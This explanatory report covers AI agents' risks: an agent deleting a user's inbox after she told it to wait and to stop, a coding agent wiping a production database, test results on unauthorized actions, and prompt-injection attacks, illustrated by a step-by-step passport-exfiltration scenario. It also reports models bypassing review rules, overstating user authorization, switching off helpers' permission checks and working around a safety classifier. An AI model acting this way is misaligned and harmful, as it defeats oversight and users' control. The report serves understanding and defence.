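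Even a simple retry can be dangerous. If the connection drops just after an agent clicks the payment button, the payment may already have gone through, and clicking again may pay twice. Many payment APIs prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code that a program sends with a payment request and reuses for any retry, so that the service carries out the payment only once. An agent filling in a web form usually can't add such a code, so it has to look for a confirmation email or a pending charge before it tries again.

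### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted a large amount of email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who ran it on a Mac mini. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox before she connected it to her real one. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

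Yue had told the agent to "Confirm before acting", but it began rapidly deleting her inbox anyway (Fortune, 2026). When she told it to stop from her phone, it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails, so it is uncertain how many she lost.

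Yue blamed the size of her real inbox. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the harness compresses the earlier part into a summary, which is called context compaction. The summary apparently left out her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one, so the cause isn't completely settled.

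The weeks of success on the test inbox were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even 300 flawless runs in a row would only make an error rate above 1% unlikely, and only if the real work resembled the test. The test inbox was small and may never have triggered compaction.

The rule against acting without permission was also only text that the agent had to remember. Yue would have been safer if the email service had let the agent read messages but not delete them, because then the agent couldn't have deleted anything even if it forgot the rule. Many email services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks, so they can be recovered. If the agent had answered 200 emails instead of deleting them, Yue couldn't have taken the replies back.

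### The deleted database

Two months later, a coding agent caused a more expensive accident. Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, wrote on 25 April 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's production database, which holds its customers' live data. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and disrupted the business for 30 hours.

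The agent had been working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. But its access token, a kind of password for programs, had broad permissions and also worked on the live system. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent deleted the database and its backups with a single API call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it stored the backups on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model.

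Leib reports that PocketOS at first had to rebuild what it could by hand but has since recovered its data. The deletion was therefore reversible, but rental companies had to manage without their records for a day or more.

This was coding work, but none of coding's usual advantages helped. Version control couldn't restore the customers' bookings because they weren't in the repository. The staging system was supposed to be a sandbox, but the token connected it to the live system. The backups were deleted along with the original data. A personal agent that suggests recipes would have been much safer than this coding agent. The risk depends at least as much on whether an agent can reach a live system as on whether it writes code or runs errands.

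Similar accidents have happened in other kinds of work. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted a year of lecture notes along with the syllabus. Another agent, which had access to a production server, reportedly erased the finished season of a TV show weeks before its release (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). We can't judge how common these accidents are from such stories, because they make the news for being dramatic and nobody knows how many uneventful sessions there were for each one.

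### Testing for destructive and unauthorized actions

AI companies run controlled tests to measure how often their models make such errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, including email, web browsing, project management and sales. OpenAI deliberately included ambiguous instructions, files that are easy to confuse and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

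It ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user, such as before making a purchase. Users get the policy by default. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
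| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorized message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra did much better than Sol even without the policy, so most of its improvement comes from the model itself. The policy alone cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths. Such a policy works only while it remains in the model's context, and Yue's instruction apparently didn't stay there long enough.

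Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, destroyed nothing in these tests, but it still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of runs with the policy on. Such mistakes are a particular concern for personal agents. The tasks were designed to cause mistakes, so these rates overstate the danger of an ordinary errand. However, a few hundred runs in which nothing was destroyed can't rule out a rare disaster.

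OpenAI also tested how models react to a barrier, such as a denied request for access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside safeguards that might have stopped the agents.

To estimate how often serious misbehavior happens in normal coding work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. Astra and Sol each continued from a point in the original conversation, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls. A monitor looked for behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

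Astra's rate is about one in 1,600. If the risk were the same for every task, a team that gave Astra 1,000 tasks would have a 47% chance of at least one such incident. In one flagged run, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it edited a deployment script to bypass a rule that only reviewed code could go live. The PocketOS deletion also involved a token that gave an agent more access than its task needed.

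The replay probably missed some of what would happen in real use. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

Clear limits can greatly reduce harmful actions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500.

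Anthropic's results show a similar improvement. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a 0.8% failure rate for the model in tests of reckless actions, down from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder test based on coding sessions, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18–25% of these cases, and Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS accident, did so in 40–48%.

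In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model recognized these actions as transgressive while taking them. If so, explaining the rules more clearly won't prevent all such actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the new model was less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring still caught it working around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it also started helper agents with their permission checks switched off. In these cases it was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own.

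Such incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's one in 1,600, which counts whole runs. If a completion is a single response from the model, a long task may contain hundreds of them. At a rate of 0.01%, a task with 100 completions would have a 1% chance of at least one incident, which could matter to someone who delegates long tasks every day.

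## Private data and hostile instructions

An agent can also do harm by following a stranger's instructions. Personal agents read emails, web pages and documents that other people wrote, and an attacker can plant text in any of these that the agent mistakes for an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Coding agents are vulnerable to it too, but an attack on a personal agent usually puts more at risk.

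### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has all three.

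- Without private data, the agent may obey the attacker but has nothing secret to send.
- Without outside content, the attacker has no way to give the agent orders. It might still send someone the wrong file by mistake.
- Without a way to send information out, the attacker can distort the agent's summary of an inbox but never receives anything from it.

Some ways of sending data out are not obvious. For example, an agent that can open any web address can include private data in the address, and whoever runs that site can then read it.

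The argument covers only theft. An attacker who wants an agent to delete files or pay a bill doesn't need to receive any data. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers such cases by treating access to sensitive systems like access to private data, and making any lasting change like sending messages. It advises developers to give an agent at most two of the three abilities unless a person supervises it.

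Most errands require an agent to use private data, read text from outsiders and send information out, while many coding tasks can do without one of the three. To rebook a family's flight, for example, an agent has to use their passport details, read what the airline writes and submit a form.

### A message from the rebooking desk

Suppose the parent with the cancelled flight has an assistant that can search her mailbox, read messages and send replies. A stranger hears about the cancellation and emails thousands of people a notice that seems to come from the airline's rebooking desk. The email includes a passage in tiny, pale type addressed to any AI assistant that reads it.

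1. The parent asks her assistant to go through today's email and deal with anything about the flight.
2. The harness fetches 14 new messages, including the stranger's, and passes their text to the model along with her request.
3. The model treats the hidden passage as part of the job. It searches the mailbox for passport scans and finds four.
4. It attaches them to a reply and sends it to the stranger.
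5. It reports that it has answered the airline.

The parent had allowed the assistant to read, search and reply to her email, so the email provider had no reason to block any single step. Nobody stole a password or broke into the email service. The parent may find the reply in her sent folder, but she can't take it back.

The attack would have failed if the assistant had been unable to open old attachments, had ignored mail from unknown senders or had been allowed to reply only to her contacts. But each limit would also make the assistant less useful. For example, the airline's real rebooking desk probably isn't among her contacts either, so an assistant that could reply only to contacts couldn't answer it.

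In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed a similar weakness in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Through the flaw, called EchoLeak, a single email could make the assistant leak internal company data, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### Why models take orders from data

A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of every email it opens as one long sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison as writing that models can't reliably judge the importance of an instruction by where it came from. Developers mark where each part begins, and they train models to rank the developer's rules above the user's request and both above text from tools. But the model only learns a tendency to follow this ranking,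 and nothing inside the model enforces it.

Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed commands into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found a way to make the same separation inside a language model.

A useful agent also can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. The expense claim in OSWorld 2.0 requires the agent to follow a written guide and respond to a new email. A real airline might well ask the parent for passport numbers. Whether such a request is hostile depends on who sent it, and the agent may not be able to tell that from the text alone. According to a summary by the security company Penligent, OpenAI advised in March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation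 con artists use on people, more than crude override commands.

Models are better at resisting attacks in the chat itself than attacks that come through tools and outside content, which are the kind personal agents mostly face. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks in the chat but failed more often against the other kind.

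### What a coding sandbox keeps out

Coding agents read text written by strangers in bug reports, documentation and downloaded packages, and this text can contain hostile instructions. A sandbox limits the damage those instructions can do. It holds a copy of one project and no private files such as passport scans, the operator can switch off internet access, and anything the attacker breaks is deleted with the copy. These limits barely hinder the agent, because it can fix a bug in a discount calculation without reading anyone's email.

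Real sandboxes are often less secure than this. Project folders may hold passwords for other services, the code itself may be secret, and agents often need the internet to install packages or read manuals. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. These could get the agent to collect login credentials and code from the user's workspace, then use a browser to send them to a malicious site. The coding tool had all three abilities, so it was as exposed as the parent's email assistant.

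### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that get an agent to do what the attacker wants. In early 2026 it seemed to depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

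The attempts were correlated, with some scenarios much easier to break than others. If they had been independent, the attacker would have reached 79% after only eight tries and almost 100% after 200 (1 − 0.822^200). The 78.6% equals 11 out of 14, and Anthropic's later computer-use test has 14 scenarios, so the attacker probably broke 11 of 14 scenarios here and failed in the other three, even with 200 tries at each.

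Four other results are lower than they would be if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the two for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports the other two.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
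| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| | | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

If an agent resists an attack, repeating the attack may not help the attacker, because the results of repeated attempts are correlated. But an attack that works on one person's agent will probably also work on other people's, if they use the same agent in a similar way.

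By July, coding no longer looked clearly safer than other settings. For models that reasoned before acting, Anthropic's Opus 5 card reports both the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and desktop tests and ten in the browser test.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
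| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Desktop | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Per attempt, Opus 5 was as easy to fool in coding as on the desktop, and the attacker eventually succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios. The coding rate might have been even higher if the coding attacker had practiced directly on the test cases, as the desktop attacker did, instead of only on earlier models. The scenarios also differ, so the results don't prove that coding is riskier. But they suggest that coding agents are now relatively safe more because of what the sandbox keeps out than because the model resists attacks better when it reads code.

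The browser average is misleading for an individual user because, without safeguards, all the successful attacks came from 11 scenarios, in which attacks worked about 43% of the time.

### Comparing companies

Until recently, AI companies had published few prompt injection results to compare. After Anthropic published its Opus 4.8 system card in May 2026, VentureBeat counted the settings in which each company had reported such results and found four for Anthropic, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

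Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection is now the best common benchmark. It builds on a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes. Attackers try to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models, while OpenAI used a set of 1,810 attacks for its GPT-6 Astra card. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

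| Model | 1,130 attacks | 1,810 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 8.5% |

Sol did worse on the larger set, so Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. If Astra's rate differed between the sets in the same proportion as Sol's, it would be about 6% on the smaller one, though that is only a rough guess. The test conditions also differed, since Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards and Astra had its safeguards on.

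Astra is still a large improvement on Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, attacks using planted instructions succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against Sol. In a separate browsing task, both models could find a message board full of improper suggestions, such as disclosing private information or approving illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so Sol's rate is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary browsing.

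Newer results are mixed. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio, has produced successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results, but the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if a program can confirm it.

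### Attackers who adapt

No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Opus 5 had its safeguards on. But the scenarios aren't a random sample of real situations, and real attackers will look for situations that nobody tested. Even if the sample were random, up to 2.3% of real situations could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence).

Defences often fail once attackers study them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Anthropic cites in the Opus 5 card, tested 12 published defences. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but attacks adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

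Anthropic's own browser tests show how much a score depends on the attacks. In tests of Anthropic's browser extension in late 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 without safeguards succeeded 8.0% of the time. Half a year later, the rate for the newer Opus 4.8 was 31.5%. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists one browser scenario out of 148 in which an attack succeeded without safeguards. For Mythos 5, the later card lists 71 out of 129. Better attacks are a more likely explanation than much more vulnerable models, because the two Mythos models had similar rates on the desktop, at 0.43% and 0.82%. The later test uses attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, and includes only situations in which the agent is certain to see the attack.

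Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests are harsher than reality because a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every try. This argument is fair for a company's internal agent but weaker for a personal agent that anyone can subscribe to, because an attacker can practice on their own account and send out only the attacks that work. The provider may notice the practice runs, but it has to pick them out from millions of ordinary sessions.

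A low success rate can also add up to many victims. If a million people's agents each read one well-made attack a year and 0.2% of the attacks succeed, there would be 2,000 thefts a year, possibly all using the same few tricks. The developer can block a trick once someone reports it, but by then the early victims have already lost their data.

In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier said that no AI agents were secure against these attacks (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The zero in that article's headline result doesn't refute either statement, because it comes from one company's safeguards, one product and one collection of attacks. But attack success rates without safeguards fell roughly tenfold between Opus 4.8 and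 Opus 5 in three different settings, which is much faster progress than Schneier's remark would suggest. People use email even though they still fall for scams, so the remaining question is how much a successful attack can take.

### What defences cost

Training inconveniences users less than any other defence. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate attacks, then trains its models to resist them while still completing legitimate tasks. Users notice nothing unless the model becomes too suspicious and ignores a real request from an airline. Training makes models less likely to obey planted text, but doesn't guarantee that they won't.

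Detectors add a second barrier. Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. Its auto mode also uses a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to block dangerous actions. An attack then has to get past both. The quality of the detector matters a great deal. The original safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension reduced attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a similar mix at Microsoft, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognize it and also runs a separate detector.

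False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose one document in 100,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 99% of hostile documents but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. An agent that reads 200 documents a day would stop for a false alarm about every five days, and its user might learn to dismiss the warnings. According to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several subscription plans in 2026, so it apparently finds the interruptions tolerable for programmers.

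Agents may also treat a false alarm as an obstacle. Anthropic describes a case in which a classifier wrongly flagged a code change by an early version of Opus 5. The model ran the classifier itself, found which part of the change had triggered the flag, and worked around it.

A developer can instead remove one of the three abilities. An agent can browse without being logged in to anything, open only approved sites, or ask before it sends a message. OpenAI has advised people who use the agent in its Atlas browser to keep it logged out when a task doesn't need an account. This protects well against theft because a logged-out agent can reach little private data. It can still compare fares, but it can't change the family's booking. Asking before each message keeps the agent useful but takes up the user's time, and she may approve a bad message without reading it. Such limits interfere much less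 with a coding agent's work, so its developers can set stricter ones.

The most ambitious designs use software outside the model to keep trusted instructions separate from untrusted data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes one called CaMeL. Suppose the parent asks the agent to send her mother the new arrival time. The main model receives only that request and writes a short program that finds the airline's email, extracts the arrival time, and sends it to her mother's address. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the time. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

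A hidden passage in the email, however persuasive, can't add a step or change the recipient, because the model that wrote the program never received the email. The passage could still make the second model return a false arrival time. CaMeL therefore limits what an attacker can do but doesn't make an email's content trustworthy.

On AgentDojo, a test with 97 office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks how information flows and enforces fixed rules about it.

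The drawbacks are probably greater for open-ended errands. If the parent asks her agent to do whatever the airline needs, nobody can write the program before reading the airline's email. The developer also has to write rules about who may receive which data, and the agent has to ask the user about cases the rules don't cover. Such designs suit routine jobs with predictable steps, which conventional software can often do already.

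### Oversharing without an attacker

An agent can also reveal private information when nobody is trying to steal it. Suppose the parent asks her agent to tell the school that her son will miss Monday's class. The agent finds the cancelled flight in her inbox, along with a letter from the boy's psychologist, and mentions both to be helpful. The message is true and comes from an authorized sender, and a detector would find no hostile instruction.

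Whether it is appropriate to share a fact depends on the recipient and the purpose. The psychologist's letter belongs in an email to the boy's doctor but not in one to the airline. An agent has to infer such norms, because few people spell them out when they delegate an errand. In 2024 Shao and colleagues tested this with PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which a model with access to private records writes a message for its user. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy.

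Newer models do better, though the most comparable recent measurement comes from a different test. In the deliberately confusing workplace tests from the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI also counted how often two smaller GPT-5.6 models disclosed data they shouldn't have.

| Model | Data leaks without confirmation policy | With confirmation policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% |
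| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The confirmation policy cut the older models' leaks by roughly 40–50% but didn't help Astra. With the policy on, Astra leaked data about as often as Terra, a less capable model from the previous generation. This may be because the policy covers when to ask for permission, not what to leave out of a message. A user who approves an email to the school may also miss the extra sentence.

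Coding agents overshare too. In OSWorld 2.0, one uploaded a secret access key along with a project. But keys tend to have recognizable formats, so a simple program can often spot one before it leaves the sandbox, while no program can reliably tell that a psychologist's letter doesn't belong in a note to a school. The safest approach is to give an agent only the records it needs, but with an instruction like "Handle my travel", nobody knows in advance which records those are.

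## Other companies' services, payments and liability

A personal agent works through shops, airlines and banks, which don't have to deal with it. Better models don't remove this limit. Even an agent that never made a mistake or leaked private information couldn't rebook a family's flight if the airline refused. Coding agents need much less cooperation. A compiler runs no matter who or what starts it, and open-source licences let anyone use the code, with or without an agent.

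Companies may refuse to deal with agents. Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026) cites a CNBC report of 27 November 2026 that United Airlines was among the companies that block or limit them. A block matters little when other shops sell the same television, but only the airline that cancelled a flight can move passengers to another at no charge, and only the shop that took a payment can refund it.

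Errands that involve several companies are even harder. If 70% of companies accepted agents and each decided independently, an errand that needed three particular companies would be possible only 34% of the time (0.7³), however good the agent was.

### A program interface or the ordinary website

A company can offer agents an interface built for programs. Anthropic released a common format for such interfaces, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. An airline that supports MCP runs a server, and the agent's harness requests a list of tools from it. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description and the inputs it requires, such as a booking reference and a new date. The parent can sign in on the airline's own page and give the agent permission to change bookings, so the agent never handles her password.

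If the airline offers a tool for searching flights but none for refunds, the agent can't get a refund with a tool. Its other option is to use the website as a person would.

| | Program interface | Ordinary website |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent can do | Only what the company has chosen to offer | Most of what a customer can do |
| Changes | Usually announced, with the old version kept for a while | Any day, without notice |
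| When a step fails | A structured error message | A page that the agent has to interpret |
| Access to an account | A limited permission that the user can withdraw | Often the user's own login |
| How the company keeps agents out | It doesn't issue a permission, or it cancels one | Login checks, puzzles for humans, blocking software and terms of service |

MCP standardizes how a tool is described but can't guarantee that the description is true. A dishonest company could even plant instructions for the agent in the description. For routine jobs with a reputable company, though, the interface is clearly the better way for an agent to use the service, and the main problem is that many companies don't offer one for the task the agent has to do.

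Agents often get stuck when an online shop asks them to log in at checkout, and some need a person to solve a Captcha, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) reports that companies also block agents for security reasons or mistake them for scrapers, programs that copy a site's content in bulk. An August audit by the security company Billions Network found that Target sometimes blocked shopping agents by accident. American Express has told customers that agents using their credentials to sign in may no longer be able to connect.

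Some companies allow part of an errand. Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out. Walmart's site welcomes agents, and Shopify, which runs online shops for other merchants, welcomed Meta's Muse in September while Amazon banned it, as Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, reports. Williams Sonoma has banned outside agents but has an "AI Sous Chef" of its own, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?*

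Amazon has gone furthest. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports three objections from Amazon: Meta never told it that Muse would access the store, Muse doesn't identify itself, and Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment methods from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Meta declined, and on 20 September Amazon began showing Muse's users a notice that the agent violated Amazon's terms.

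Websites traditionally turn programs away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, which compliant programs follow. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that this would not have worked against Muse, because the file identifies programs by name and Muse gave no name that Amazon could list.

An agent's maker has little reason to identify its agent to a shop that will probably block it, but the shop has good reason to distrust an agent that hides. One side has to give the other a reason to cooperate, and for now that mostly means negotiating a commercial deal. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to work with outside agents eventually, provided the "value exchange" is right. If Amazon gets the terms it wants, the remaining obstacle for many errands may be a contract between two companies, which the user never sees.

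### Is the user's permission enough?

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over the shopping assistant in its Comet browser. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to go next. The user is logged in to her own Amazon account and has asked the assistant to act for her, so the dispute is about whether Amazon must also agree.

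Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against accessing computers without authorization, and on a similar California law. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' accounts without identifying itself and looked just like a human visitor. Amazon also had a strong precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission.

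Perplexity replied that its users were the ones accessing Amazon, and compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. It also argued that Amazon mainly wanted to protect its own AI shopping tools and its advertising revenue, since an agent skips the ads that a human shopper sees (GeekWire, *Judge blocks Perplexity's AI bot from shopping on Amazon*).

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a company that advertises Amazon's goods as part of its own service. It is weaker for a browser that a customer runs at home, because restaurants don't control how customers read their menus. Perplexity may well be right about the advertising, but a shop with a selfish motive can still have the right to set its own rules. When Amazon asked the appeals court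 to reconsider, it argued that site owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). This safety argument has some merit, because an agent's maker can't see most of what happens inside Amazon's systems.

The district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney found that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of them while the case continued, but stays prevented the order from ever taking effect, according to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard?*

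On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent. The anti-hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the court held that the agent is a tool and the customer is the person using it. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's further challenge to the ruling (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

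The August ruling did not create a general right to send agents to any site. Amazon can still block agents by technical means, and the court noted that it can still regulate customers' access through its terms of service. The judges also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, such as negligence. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, suggests that Amazon might sue Perplexity's users instead if they are the ones accessing the site. Suing customers would be bad for business, but Amazon could easily close their accounts.

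The ruling also depended on how Comet works. Each of OpenAI's dots uses a separate cloud computer, so its requests to a shop come from a machine that OpenAI provides, and a court could find that OpenAI is accessing the shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that the result may differ for agents with other designs.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the statement was about whether those servers ever connected to Amazon's, the accusation would undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

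The latest decision seems to favor Amazon. EPIC's *Bloomberg Law*, a 3 December 2026 notice from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, refers to a new Amazon ruling that allowed anti-hacking claims. Megan Iorio, a lawyer at the center, called the decision "dangerous" because the law wasn't meant to criminalize consumers who use different tools on their own accounts. The notice doesn't name the court or the defendant, but the case is most likely the amended one against Perplexity. Allowing a claim usually only lets it continue, so Amazon would still have to prove its allegations. For now, a developer can't assume that the user's permission is enough.

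### Paying, step by step

Suppose the airline does accept agents, and the parent is willing to pay up to $1,600 for four seats tomorrow. Visa, Mastercard and Google have each designed a scheme for payments made by agents. They overlap, but each is most useful for a different part of the problem.

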